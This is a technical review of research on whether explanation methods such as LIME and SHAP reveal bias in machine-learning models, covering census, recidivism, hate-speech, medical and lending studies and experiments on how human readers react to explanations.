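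With exact SHAP values, a model that achieves equal treatment must also achieve demographic parity in its scores. This is because each score is the sum of a constant and the SHAP values, which are independent of group under equal treatment. LIME doesn't provide this guarantee because its intercepts and errors can differ between groups.

The same theorem shows a problem with calling this "equal treatment". Any model that fails demographic parity must also fail the test, including a perfectly accurate one if the groups repay at different rates. A model that used only missed payments, and counted them identically for everyone, would fail if one group had missed more. Mougan and colleagues criticise demographic parity because it can force a model to prefer members of one group, yet their own definition requires demographic parity and more. A high AUC is therefore a reason for the auditor to explain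 the inspector and find out which features revealed people's group, but it does not establish that the model treated similar people differently.

The test has a practical advantage over equal opportunity because it can be run without knowing who would have repaid, although it does require knowing each person's group.

### A full test on census data

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, built a pipeline that explains individual predictions, averages the explanations by group and compares the averages. They tested it on random forests that predicted whether a person had a high income, using the Adult data (48,842 people from the 1994 US census survey) and 2023 survey data for 203,278 people in California and 20,970 in Louisiana.

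The researchers ran LIME with its default settings and an exact version of SHAP. They also used DiCE, which looks for a small change to a person's record that would reverse the prediction. They explained the predictions for 100 people for each group and type of outcome, or 50 in Louisiana.

The table compares the models' decisions with the attributions for sex and race. A positive number indicates an advantage for men over women, or for white people over Black people. The last column gives the gap after the researchers retrained the model without the attribute.

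| Data and attribute | Gap in high-income predictions | Gap in LIME weight | Gap in SHAP value | Prediction gap without the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 points | 0.132 | 0.014 | 15.2 points |
| California, sex | 10.8 points | 0.116 | 0.076 | 6.4 points |
| Louisiana, sex | 25.6 points | 0.216 | 0.194 | 12.9 points |
| Adult, race | 9.9 points | 0.002 | −0.092 | 10.2 points |
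| California, race | 13.7 points | 0.030 | 0.000 | 12.4 points |
| Louisiana, race | 26.1 points | 0.095 | 0.085 | 15.5 points |

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that when a model's outcomes are unequal, its explanations tend to show similar signs of inequality. The results for sex support this. In both LIME and SHAP, sex counted in men's favor, most strongly in Louisiana, where the prediction gap was widest. In an extra test on reoffending data, where the model treated men worse than women, sex counted against men. The results for race are less consistent. On the Adult data, the model predicted high incomes for white people more often, but LIME's weights on race hardly differed between groups, and SHAP's differed in the opposite direction.

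One reason for caution is that, for the comparison with demographic parity, the researchers ran LIME and SHAP only on people the model had predicted to be high earners. This left out anyone the model would have predicted to be a high earner if not for their sex or race.

LIME's figures also barely differed by type of outcome. On the Adult data, the gap in the weight on sex was 0.132 for everyone predicted to be a high earner, 0.131 for correct predictions and 0.132 for wrong ones. This is probably because default tabular LIME averages over such a wide area that nearly everyone of the same sex gets the same weight. If so, the gap measures the model's average response to sex and gives little information about the people in the sample.

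DiCE did examine people with unfavourable predictions. On the Adult data, its suggested changes included sex 43 percentage points more often for women than for men, and race 66 points more often for Black people than for white people. Women also needed larger changes, with an average distance of 5.11 between the original and altered records, compared with 3.91 for men. The researchers describe this pattern as consistent, but there were exceptions. Among people in Louisiana whom the model wrongly predicted to be low earners, men needed slightly larger changes than women.

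#### Withholding sex or race from the model

Withholding sex halved the prediction gap in Louisiana but hardly changed it in the Adult data. Withholding race slightly widened the gap in the Adult data. Accuracy fell only a little, from 82% to 81% on the Adult data.

The explanations suggest why the gaps remained. In the Adult data, marital status and family relationship became more influential when the model no longer had the sex column, and both are strongly correlated with sex. The relationship column has separate categories for husbands and wives. In the two newer datasets, sex was correlated mainly with occupation.

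The researchers could see this shift because they had both versions of the model. An outside auditor usually has only the version that leaves out sex, and would see that marital status matters without knowing that the model relied on it more once sex was removed. Even with both versions, chance differences between training runs could explain some of the shift.

Papanikou and colleagues checked their rankings by replacing the highest-ranked features with average values in 500 records. The model's predicted probabilities fell faster than when they replaced features in random order. This is good evidence that the methods found influential features, but it does not show that they divided credit correctly between sex and marital status.

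### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

Two studies from Catalonia used group metrics to find bias and explanations to look for its causes. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) and *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (Miron, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) analysed records of young offenders who finished their sentences in 2010. They focused on 855 people whom professionals had assessed with SAVRY, a questionnaire with 24 risk factors. The models predicted who would reoffend by the end of 2015.

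In the later study, the best models had an AUC of about 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the questionnaire's total score and 0.66 for the professionals' final judgement. But the models were less fair. Tolan and colleagues found that, among people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly rated foreigners as high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards. Miron and colleagues found that logistic regression made this mistake three or four times as often for men as for women when its inputs included demographics and criminal history. The questionnaire's total score mostly stayed within the researchers' limits for both comparisons.

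Miron and colleagues then explained every prediction with LIME, added up each feature's importance across the predictions and took the square root of the total, much as SP-LIME does. The results below cover 20 runs of a neural network that used all the features, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Feature | Mean importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigner or Spaniard | 164 | 29 |
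| Sex | 155 | 14 |
| National group | 137 | 18 |
| The next seven features | 120 to 124 | 13 to 16 |

The protected attributes stand out in the ranking, which fits the gaps in error rates. The order of the other seven is mostly noise. The ranking cannot show that the model's errors fell more heavily on men than on women, or by how much, because it doesn't give the direction of each attribute's effect or take actual outcomes into account.

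The researchers changed the training data in two ways to investigate the causes, not as remedies. First, they resampled the data so that the groups had equal reoffending rates. The original rates were 40% for men and 20% for women, and 46% for foreigners and 32% for Spaniards. Second, they transformed the features to remove information about sex or nationality. Both changes usually reduced the gaps in error rates, but sometimes overcorrected.

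Resampling by sex reduced the gap between men and women, but sex rose from second to first in the logistic regression's ranking. An auditor who looked only at the ranking could have concluded that resampling had made the model less fair. The ranking was even less informative after the researchers removed information about sex. The top ten features were then all questionnaire items, but their scores ranged only from 121 to 123, with standard deviations of about 23.

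The researchers also trained models on the questionnaire alone, without sex or nationality. These models still wrongly rated too many defendants of Maghrebi (north-west African) origin as high risk. Group metrics showed this disparity, even though no explanation could list nationality as a reason.

The evidence has limits. Only 108 of the 855 people were women, and the label recorded rearrests, not reoffending itself. The researchers knew of no court that used such a model.

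### Changing only the protected attribute

An auditor who can query a model can also test it without explanations or outcome data, by changing only the protected attribute in a real application and comparing the two scores. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk score is above 0.75. If a woman's application scores 0.77 and the same application scores 0.73 with her sex changed to male, her sex caused the refusal.

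This input-swap test needs only two queries per applicant and doesn't require choosing a kernel width or baseline. Repeating it for every applicant shows how many decisions would change and in which direction.

An auditor can change the protected attribute to test a model only if the model receives that attribute as an input. The test also leaves proxies unchanged, so an applicant whose recorded ethnicity changes still has the same postcode. Some swaps produce impossible records, such as a man listed as a "wife" in the Adult data. The auditor could change the proxies too, but would first have to decide how the rest of the application would differ if the person belonged to another group.

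Swaps are often easier with text because the auditor can replace the words that refer to a group. The quality of the test depends on whether the new sentence keeps roughly the same meaning.

### Explanations and swaps in hate-speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compared explanations with swaps on a large scale. The researchers tested whether explanations could be used to identify biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training. The models classified online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They included BERT and RoBERTa, which the researchers trained for the task, and three small general-purpose language models, which the researchers prompted to answer yes or no.

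The researchers replaced words for one race, sex or religion with words for another and measured the change in the model's probability for its original answer. For example, if a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, but 50% with Christian terms and 60% with Jewish terms, the average after replacement is 55%. The comment's unfairness score is the difference between 70% and 55%, or 15 points.

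#### Spotting biased predictions

For each comment, the researchers took the identity-word attribution with the largest absolute value. They then measured how closely these attributions tracked the unfairness scores. They tested 16 variants of explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP but not LIME. The table gives some of the correlations for race, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
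|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records the change in the score. The researchers conclude that occlusion and gradient size are effective at detecting biased predictions. The test's design partly explains the result for occlusion, because hiding an identity word is very similar to replacing it. Kernel SHAP, the method closest to LIME, did poorly, which is a reason to doubt that LIME would do well here.

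Methods with high fidelity did not always detect bias well. On BERT, the DecompX method did best on two standard tests of fidelity, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. The fidelity tests cover every word in a comment, while the swap changes only the identity words.

The researchers also asked language models whether predictions by Qwen3-4B relied on bias. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and these had a lower average unfairness score than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, which averaged 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the others. Selecting the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on identity words worked much better, as that half averaged 5.02 points and the other half 0.09.

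In a small study with 48 comments, people rated how biased each prediction seemed after seeing an explanation. The correlation between their ratings and the unfairness scores was 0.43 for unsigned occlusion, 0.25 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 for one of the gradient methods.

#### Choosing the fairer model

The researchers next compared seven versions of each trained model and four ways of prompting each language model. They ranked the candidates by average attribution to identity words on one set of comments, then checked the ranking against swap results on another set. As a baseline, they ranked the candidates by swap results on the first set.

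No explanation method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the prompted models perfectly. Many explanations also took more computation than the swaps. The researchers suggest that attempts to reduce bias also change how a model's attributions behave, which makes attributions hard to compare between models.

They also tried to predict which candidate would have the smallest gaps in accuracy and error rates between groups. Neither the explanations nor the gaps on the first set predicted this better than chance. The first set had at most 500 comments for each type of bias, so the gaps were probably too noisy to rank similar models. Direct tests can therefore also fail if the sample is small.

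#### Reducing bias during training

For the last question, the researchers added a penalty for large attributions to identity words:

total loss = classification loss + α × attribution to identity words

A larger α pushes the model harder to ignore those words. The penalty improved several, but not all, measures of fairness, usually with little loss of accuracy. With one gradient-based method on BERT, the gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in accuracy between the groups rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version chosen to minimise it.

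Training a model to have small attributions could hide its bias instead of removing it, so the researchers repeated the detection test on models trained this way. Occlusion and most measures of gradient size still tracked unfairness, but attention became much less useful, especially when the training had penalised attention. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the explanation method that a developer used to train the model.

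### Where the tests disagree

Wang and colleagues' results also show that a model can pass a swap test and still make unequal errors across groups. One way to reduce bias is to add copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. For race, this made BERT less sensitive to those words, reducing its average unfairness score from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But on real comments, which differ in more than their identity words, the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

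Four versions of the bank's model show how the tests can disagree. Assume the auditor has enough data to measure each effect.

| What the model does | Gap in average scores | Change when only the attribute is swapped | What SHAP values show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to women's risk scores, with other features balanced | Yes | Yes | Sex counts against women |
| Uses postcode as a proxy but never receives ethnicity | Yes | Nothing to swap | Postcode matters, but not why |
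| Uses postcode and missed payments, whose effects cancel between groups | No | Nothing to swap | Different reasons in each group |
| Uses ethnicity to offset the effect of postcode | No | Yes | Both features matter |

An auditor who knows which group each person belongs to should start with group metrics, because they measure unequal results whatever the cause. If the model takes the protected attribute as an input, changing only that attribute is the most direct way to find out whether it affects individual decisions. Explanations are most useful for finding other features to investigate. In the second model, for instance, SHAP would identify postcode, and the auditor could then change the postcode in real applications and count how many refusals became approvals.

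## Whether people who read explanations notice bias

An auditor can analyze thousands of explanations numerically, but in many settings one person reads one explanation and decides whether to trust the prediction. The husky experiment tested such readers with a single bad model. Later experiments included both sound and biased models, and in some, readers did not know what kind of fault to expect.

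### Searching for an unknown flaw

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether explanations can expose a spurious signal that the user doesn't suspect. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

To test this, the researchers deliberately built the flaw into some networks. The networks sorted hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified ten breeds of dog. For the flawed versions, the researchers added an artificial signal (a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

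They then checked whether each network had learned the flaw. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the class it marked. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched whichever signal they added.

Three measures compared explanations of the two kinds of model:

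- The known-signal measure takes a flawed model and an image containing the signal. It compares the explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares a flawed model's explanations with a sound model's on ordinary images. A high value is bad, because the flawed model's explanations then look normal.
- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images that contain the signal. A high value is again bad, because a sound model's explanations then look like a flawed model's.

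For heat maps, all three use a standard index of visual similarity. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results on hand X-rays for SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.29 |
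| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.49 |

SmoothGrad found the tag reasonably well when the image contained one, but mostly missed the blur. On ordinary images, the explanations of the flawed and sound models were only weakly similar, but the engineer would need a sound copy of the model to make use of this difference. The researchers concluded that the methods would not alert someone to a tag they didn't know about.

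False alarms were also a problem. When a sound model that did not rely on the tag received a tagged X-ray, SmoothGrad's explanation had a similarity of 0.53 to one that highlights only the tag. Someone who saw that explanation might reject a good model. Another method, guided backpropagation, was better at finding a known tag (0.81) but had a higher false-alarm score (0.68).

#### The experiment with 200 people

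The researchers then asked 200 people to assess dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores or the results of influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag" or "floppy ears". Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a new image. The table gives the median ratings.

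| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the flawed model with any method. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have helped a little, since the flawed model's median rating was 3, one point below the sound model's. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a model that should not have been used. With influence functions, the two models got the same median rating.

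Among the warned participants, only those using TCAV rejected the flawed model. The warning alone was not enough, since those who saw only predictions still gave the flawed model a 4. TCAV may have done better because it scores a named concept, so the reader doesn't have to interpret a highlighted patch, but someone must first think of the concept. When the researchers ran TCAV only on medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not distinguish the flawed models from the sound ones.

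Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME, and its results might differ because, unlike their four attribution methods, it does not use the network's gradients. They also tested whether automatic segmentation could isolate the planted signals. It separated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. LIME also begins by segmenting the image, so it could fail to isolate such signals too.

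Their practical advice would also apply to LIME. A user who suspects a visible signal should choose images that contain it and explain the score for the class it is thought to indicate. For example, an auditor who suspects that a hospital's tag makes a model predict arthritis should explain the arthritis score for tagged X-rays.

#### Signs of a flaw that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations often contain evidence of an unknown flaw, but in a form that people can't see. They also criticised the three measures. In a simple test, two of them barely distinguished ideal heat maps from heat maps made of random noise. The known-signal score was 1.00 for the ideal maps and 0.97 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern score was above 0.99 for both.

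The Explainer Divergence Score is an alternative that uses a trained classifier to read the explanations. For each type of flaw, researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then judged whether explanations of the remaining 60 came from flawed or sound networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy on those 60, and guessing would give 50%.

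| Explanation | First set of images | Second set of images |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training images | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

Each range covers three planted flaws: a square, a stripe and random noise. In the second set, the classifier reading heat maps was at least 98% accurate even on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would reveal the flaw to a person.

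This is strong evidence that the flaw changed the explanations, at least for simple images, but weaker evidence that an auditor could find an unknown flaw this way. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same flaw, so only the networks it was tested on were new. An auditor with one deployed model would have to guess the type of flaw, build many models that had it, and hope they resembled the deployed one. The work therefore supports research into better ways of reading explanations, but it doesn't contradict the finding that people miss flaws when they read explanations unaided.

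### Flaws that are visible but hard to interpret

A heat map can highlight the right part of an image without showing what the model found there. A trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

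The clinicians diagnosed two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs that reveal age, such as low-density bones. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

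Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did serious harm with or without heat maps. The estimated benefit of the heat maps was 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit, since 7.2 points would be more than half the loss, but it gives no good evidence that explanations protect patients from a biased model. With the standard model, the gain was larger when heat maps were shown, although the two intervals overlap considerably.

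Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. In the pneumonia example, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of disease. Recognising the snow in the husky pictures took no specialist knowledge.

Face recognition can be harder still, because the fault may not correspond to any part of the picture. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained a fair model on a balanced set of synthetic faces and two biased models on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people then each made 32 comparisons of heat maps from pairs of models. The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through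 a network to give each pixel a share of the prediction.

When the biased model's data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance (p = 0.36). When the data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not reliably indicate which model was fair.

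The second p-value probably overstates the evidence, because a binomial test assumes independent choices and each participant made several. Still, neither comparison suggests that the heat maps helped people find the fair model. A likely reason is that the bias came from poses missing from the training data. A heat map shows which parts of a face mattered to the model, but a reader can't easily infer from it that the model had never seen similar faces from the side.

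### Protected attributes and proxies

Lending models have fewer inputs than image models, and each input usually has a name, so an explanation can show that gender lowered someone's score without the reader having to interpret a heat map. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether readers notice bias when the model uses gender directly, and whether they still notice it when the model uses a proxy.

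The researchers started with real loans from Prosper, a lending website, and invented a gender for each applicant so that women were late with repayments more often than men. One model received gender as an input, and another instead received the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Both models were logistic regressions, and they calculated the explanations directly from the models' weights, so poor fidelity was not a concern.

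In each of two rounds, 350 participants predicted whether each of ten applicants would repay on time or late. They saw the model's prediction, and some also saw a bar chart of how each feature had affected it. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so women's rate of favourable predictions was 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 times men's, below the four-fifths cut-off.

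In the first round, participants received no warning of bias. Those who saw explanations were significantly more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but explanations made no significant difference to how fair participants thought it was when it used university.

In both cases, however, explanations made participants' own decisions less fair. Participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who saw only the predictions, while their acceptance of men did not change significantly in the gender condition. People could recognise that a model was unfair and still follow it more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped them rationalise the predictions.

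Participants' written reasons support this idea for the proxy. Without explanations, they relied on their own opinions of the universities. When explanations showed them that the college mattered to the model, some adopted the model's preferences and gave an innocent reason, writing that an applicant from a women's college had not attended "a good college".

Accuracy rose when people saw explanations, but the researchers had made women late more often in the data, so participants could improve their accuracy by following the bias. The rise therefore does not show that the biased advice was sensible. Skewed labels in real records could make biased advice look sensible in the same way.

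#### Telling people about the proxy

Before the second round, the researchers told every participant that the model had failed the four-fifths test. They also told some participants in the proxy condition which universities were associated with women.

Without explanations, learning about both the bias and the universities made participants more likely to call the model unfair, but didn't make their decisions significantly fairer. When they also had explanations, their decisions became fairer because they accepted more women, though their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With the model that used gender directly, participants who had explanations also accepted more women after the disclosure, but the ratio between women's and men's acceptance rates didn't improve significantly.

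No group did both rounds without any disclosure, so practice could have contributed to the changes. It probably doesn't explain them fully, since participants without explanations also had a round of practice and their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from explanations. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, participants who had both explanations and disclosures recognised bias more often than participants who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. In every condition, people working with the model made fairer decisions than the model alone, even when explanations reduced the benefit of human review.

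Noticing bias can also lead people to make the wrong corrections. A study by Schoeffer and colleagues, as summarised by Goyal and colleagues, found that people thought a model less fair when explanations highlighted protected features. Those who thought it less fair overrode more of its predictions, sometimes making the outcome less fair. Distrusting a model isn't enough to know which of its decisions to change. An input-swap test can identify those decisions if the model receives the protected attribute.

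### How the explanation presents the bias

The same numbers can be easier or harder to understand depending on how a tool displays them. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with 818 people, most of whom were not machine-learning experts. The researchers trained a model on the Adult census data and used its income predictions to recommend loans. The model had five inputs, including sex, and favoured men.

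In the main comparison, 438 participants each saw the same seven scenarios in one of six displays. One scenario showed a man and a woman side by side. Their other features were identical, but the model gave them different recommendations. The researchers asked participants what the model had decided, which feature mattered most and which way features had pushed the decision. They also asked whether the model was fair and whether participants trusted it. The scores below are totals over all seven scenarios, and only their relative sizes matter.

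| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plots | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four displays show the size and direction of each feature's effect. A ceteris-paribus plot shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies, so the reader has to work out which feature matters most. Readers of these plots understood the model less well, perceived the least bias and trusted the model most.

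The result supports LIME's layout but not its calculations, because the researchers gave all the displays the same feature order and contributions to isolate the effect of the design. They used SHAP's order by default. LIME's own weights could have differed, and the comparison excluded its usual random variation. The bias was also easy to find, because sex appeared by name and the survey repeatedly asked about discriminating factors.

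Participants who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). A statistical analysis suggested that this was because they perceived more bias. In follow-up experiments that changed one thing at a time, making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, so people did not simply distrust any model that came with an explanation. The husky experiment had not ruled out that possibility.

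Trust also rose, by 0.19 standard deviations, when the researchers changed only the display to make the model's bias less noticeable. The effect is small, but it shows that a company could make a biased model seem more trustworthy by choosing a different chart, without misreporting any numbers.

#### Describing one case or the whole model

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, compared four styles of explanation in words and simple symbols. They trained a logistic regression to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race among its inputs, and made a second version after processing the data to reduce racial bias. The 160 participants, all recruited through Mechanical Turk, each saw one version and one style:

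- Influence explanations showed the weight of every feature as a row of plus or minus signs.
- Demographic explanations gave the share of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity explanations named the changes to a single feature that would have reversed the prediction.
- Case-based explanations reported what happened to similar defendants.

Each participant rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly for each of six defendants. For two of the six, the researchers picked cases where changing the defendant's race could reverse the prediction.

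Participants rated the original model as less fair than the processed one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than other predictions. They distinguished these two kinds of prediction better with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations (p = 0.02). The evidence for other differences between explanation styles was weaker, with p-values of about 0.07.

LIME's weights look most like the influence style, although LIME calculates them for a single case. A sensitivity explanation is closer to an input-swap test, since it states that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small human study, where occlusion helped people judge bias better than Kernel SHAP did. Both results favour explanations that show the effect of a specific change over those that divide credit among many features.

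#### Showing the model's bias directly

Another approach is to show a group metric to the person making the decision. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making*, designed a chart that shows the size and direction of a model's overall bias and how much each feature contributes to it. They tested it on 48 people who decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates based on the COMPAS data. The participants made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The recommendations and charts were simulated.

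The researchers measured the absolute gap in how each participant treated different groups, such as their rates of denying parole to black and white candidates. The gaps were smallest with the charts, and the researchers concluded that the charts made decisions fairer than unaided judgement.

The unequal numbers of decisions cast doubt on this conclusion. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a smaller sample tends to produce a larger gap between denial rates even if the participant has no bias. Suppose a participant tosses a coin for every candidate. With four black and four white candidates, the expected gap is 27.3 percentage points. It drops to 19.6 with eight of each and 14.0 with sixteen of each.

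| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The observed gaps by race are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce, and the gaps by sex follow the same pattern. Daish and colleagues say they simulated the design in advance and found no significant effect from the different numbers of questions. But their measure clearly depends on those numbers, and participants' accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The experiment is therefore little evidence that the charts reduced bias. Comparing the same number of decisions in each condition would be a better test.

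### Differences between readers

People who see the same explanation may disagree about whether it shows anything wrong. About a third of the participants in Dodge and colleagues' experiment thought it was fair to use race when predicting crime, or were neutral about it. These participants did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. Sensitivity explanations lowered fairness ratings mainly among people who already objected to using race. A company that relies on its staff to report bias would therefore get different results from different reviewers, unless it told them which features the model must not use.

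Trust in machines also matters. In the same experiment, people who generally trusted machine learning became more confident in the model's fairness when they saw influence explanations. Goyal and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more made less fair decisions because they relied more on the biased model, and were less likely to notice bias through a proxy. Disclosing the bias reduced the effect of trust on decisions, though not for everyone. One participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

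Evidence from medicine gives little reassurance that professional knowledge helps people recognise an irrelevant feature. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Six used LIME and nine used SHAP. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it.

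Increased trust is useful only if the model is reliable, but just six of the studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, which used SHAP and a rule-based method, clinicians accepted the model's prediction in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast-cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, and more detail reduced their diagnostic accuracy.

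These tests covered wrong predictions in general, not bias against a group. Most studies in the review were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias in their methods. The two studies that found a safety benefit both used explanations designed to prevent uncritical agreement. One approach added friction to the decision, and another gave clinicians contrasting explanations to compare.

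## Removing a bias once it is found

Warning users about a biased model doesn't change the model, and some users will follow its outputs anyway. The model's owner can try to correct it instead, but first has to decide whether the gap between groups should be removed. France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination in a discussion paper on fairness. A disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because calling it discrimination is a judgement about norms and context.

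An owner who decides to act has five main options.

| Correction | What it changes | Fault it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a feature | The model's inputs | Use of a protected attribute, or a spurious signal in its own column | Proxies remain |
| Penalise attributions | The goal of training | A spurious signal that is hard to delete, such as a tag in an X-ray | Proxies remain |
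| Change or reweight the data | What the model learns from | Unequal decisions | Can erase real differences |
| Alter decision thresholds | The cut-off for each group | Unequal decisions or errors | Needs every applicant's group |
| Redefine the target | What the model predicts | A skewed label | Needs better records |

Thresholds are the quickest thing to change because the model stays the same. The bank in the first example approved 70% of the good payers in group A but only 50% (35 of 70) in group B. To match the 70% rate, it could relax the threshold for group B until it had approved 14 more good payers. It would probably also approve more defaulters, and it would be openly treating applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid.

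Of the five corrections, only changing the target fixes a skewed label. If a credit bureau wrongly lists 20 good payers as defaulters, the other four leave those entries in place. The bank would have to replace them, perhaps with its own payment records.

### Deleting features with LimeOut

In the 2016 newsgroup experiment, crowd workers improved a classifier by deleting words that LIME had shown them. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), in *LimeOut*, automated a similar process for sensitive features such as sex and race. Their method works as follows:

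1. The user supplies a trained model, its dataset and a list of sensitive features.
2. LimeOut picks a varied set of cases with submodular pick, explains each one with LIME, and combines the weights into a list of the ten most important features.
3. If the list contains at least two sensitive features, LimeOut treats the model as unfair. Otherwise, it does nothing.
4. For an unfair model with i sensitive features in the list, LimeOut trains i + 1 new models. Each of the first i omits one of those features, and the last omits them all.
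5. The corrected model's probability is the plain average of the new models' probabilities.

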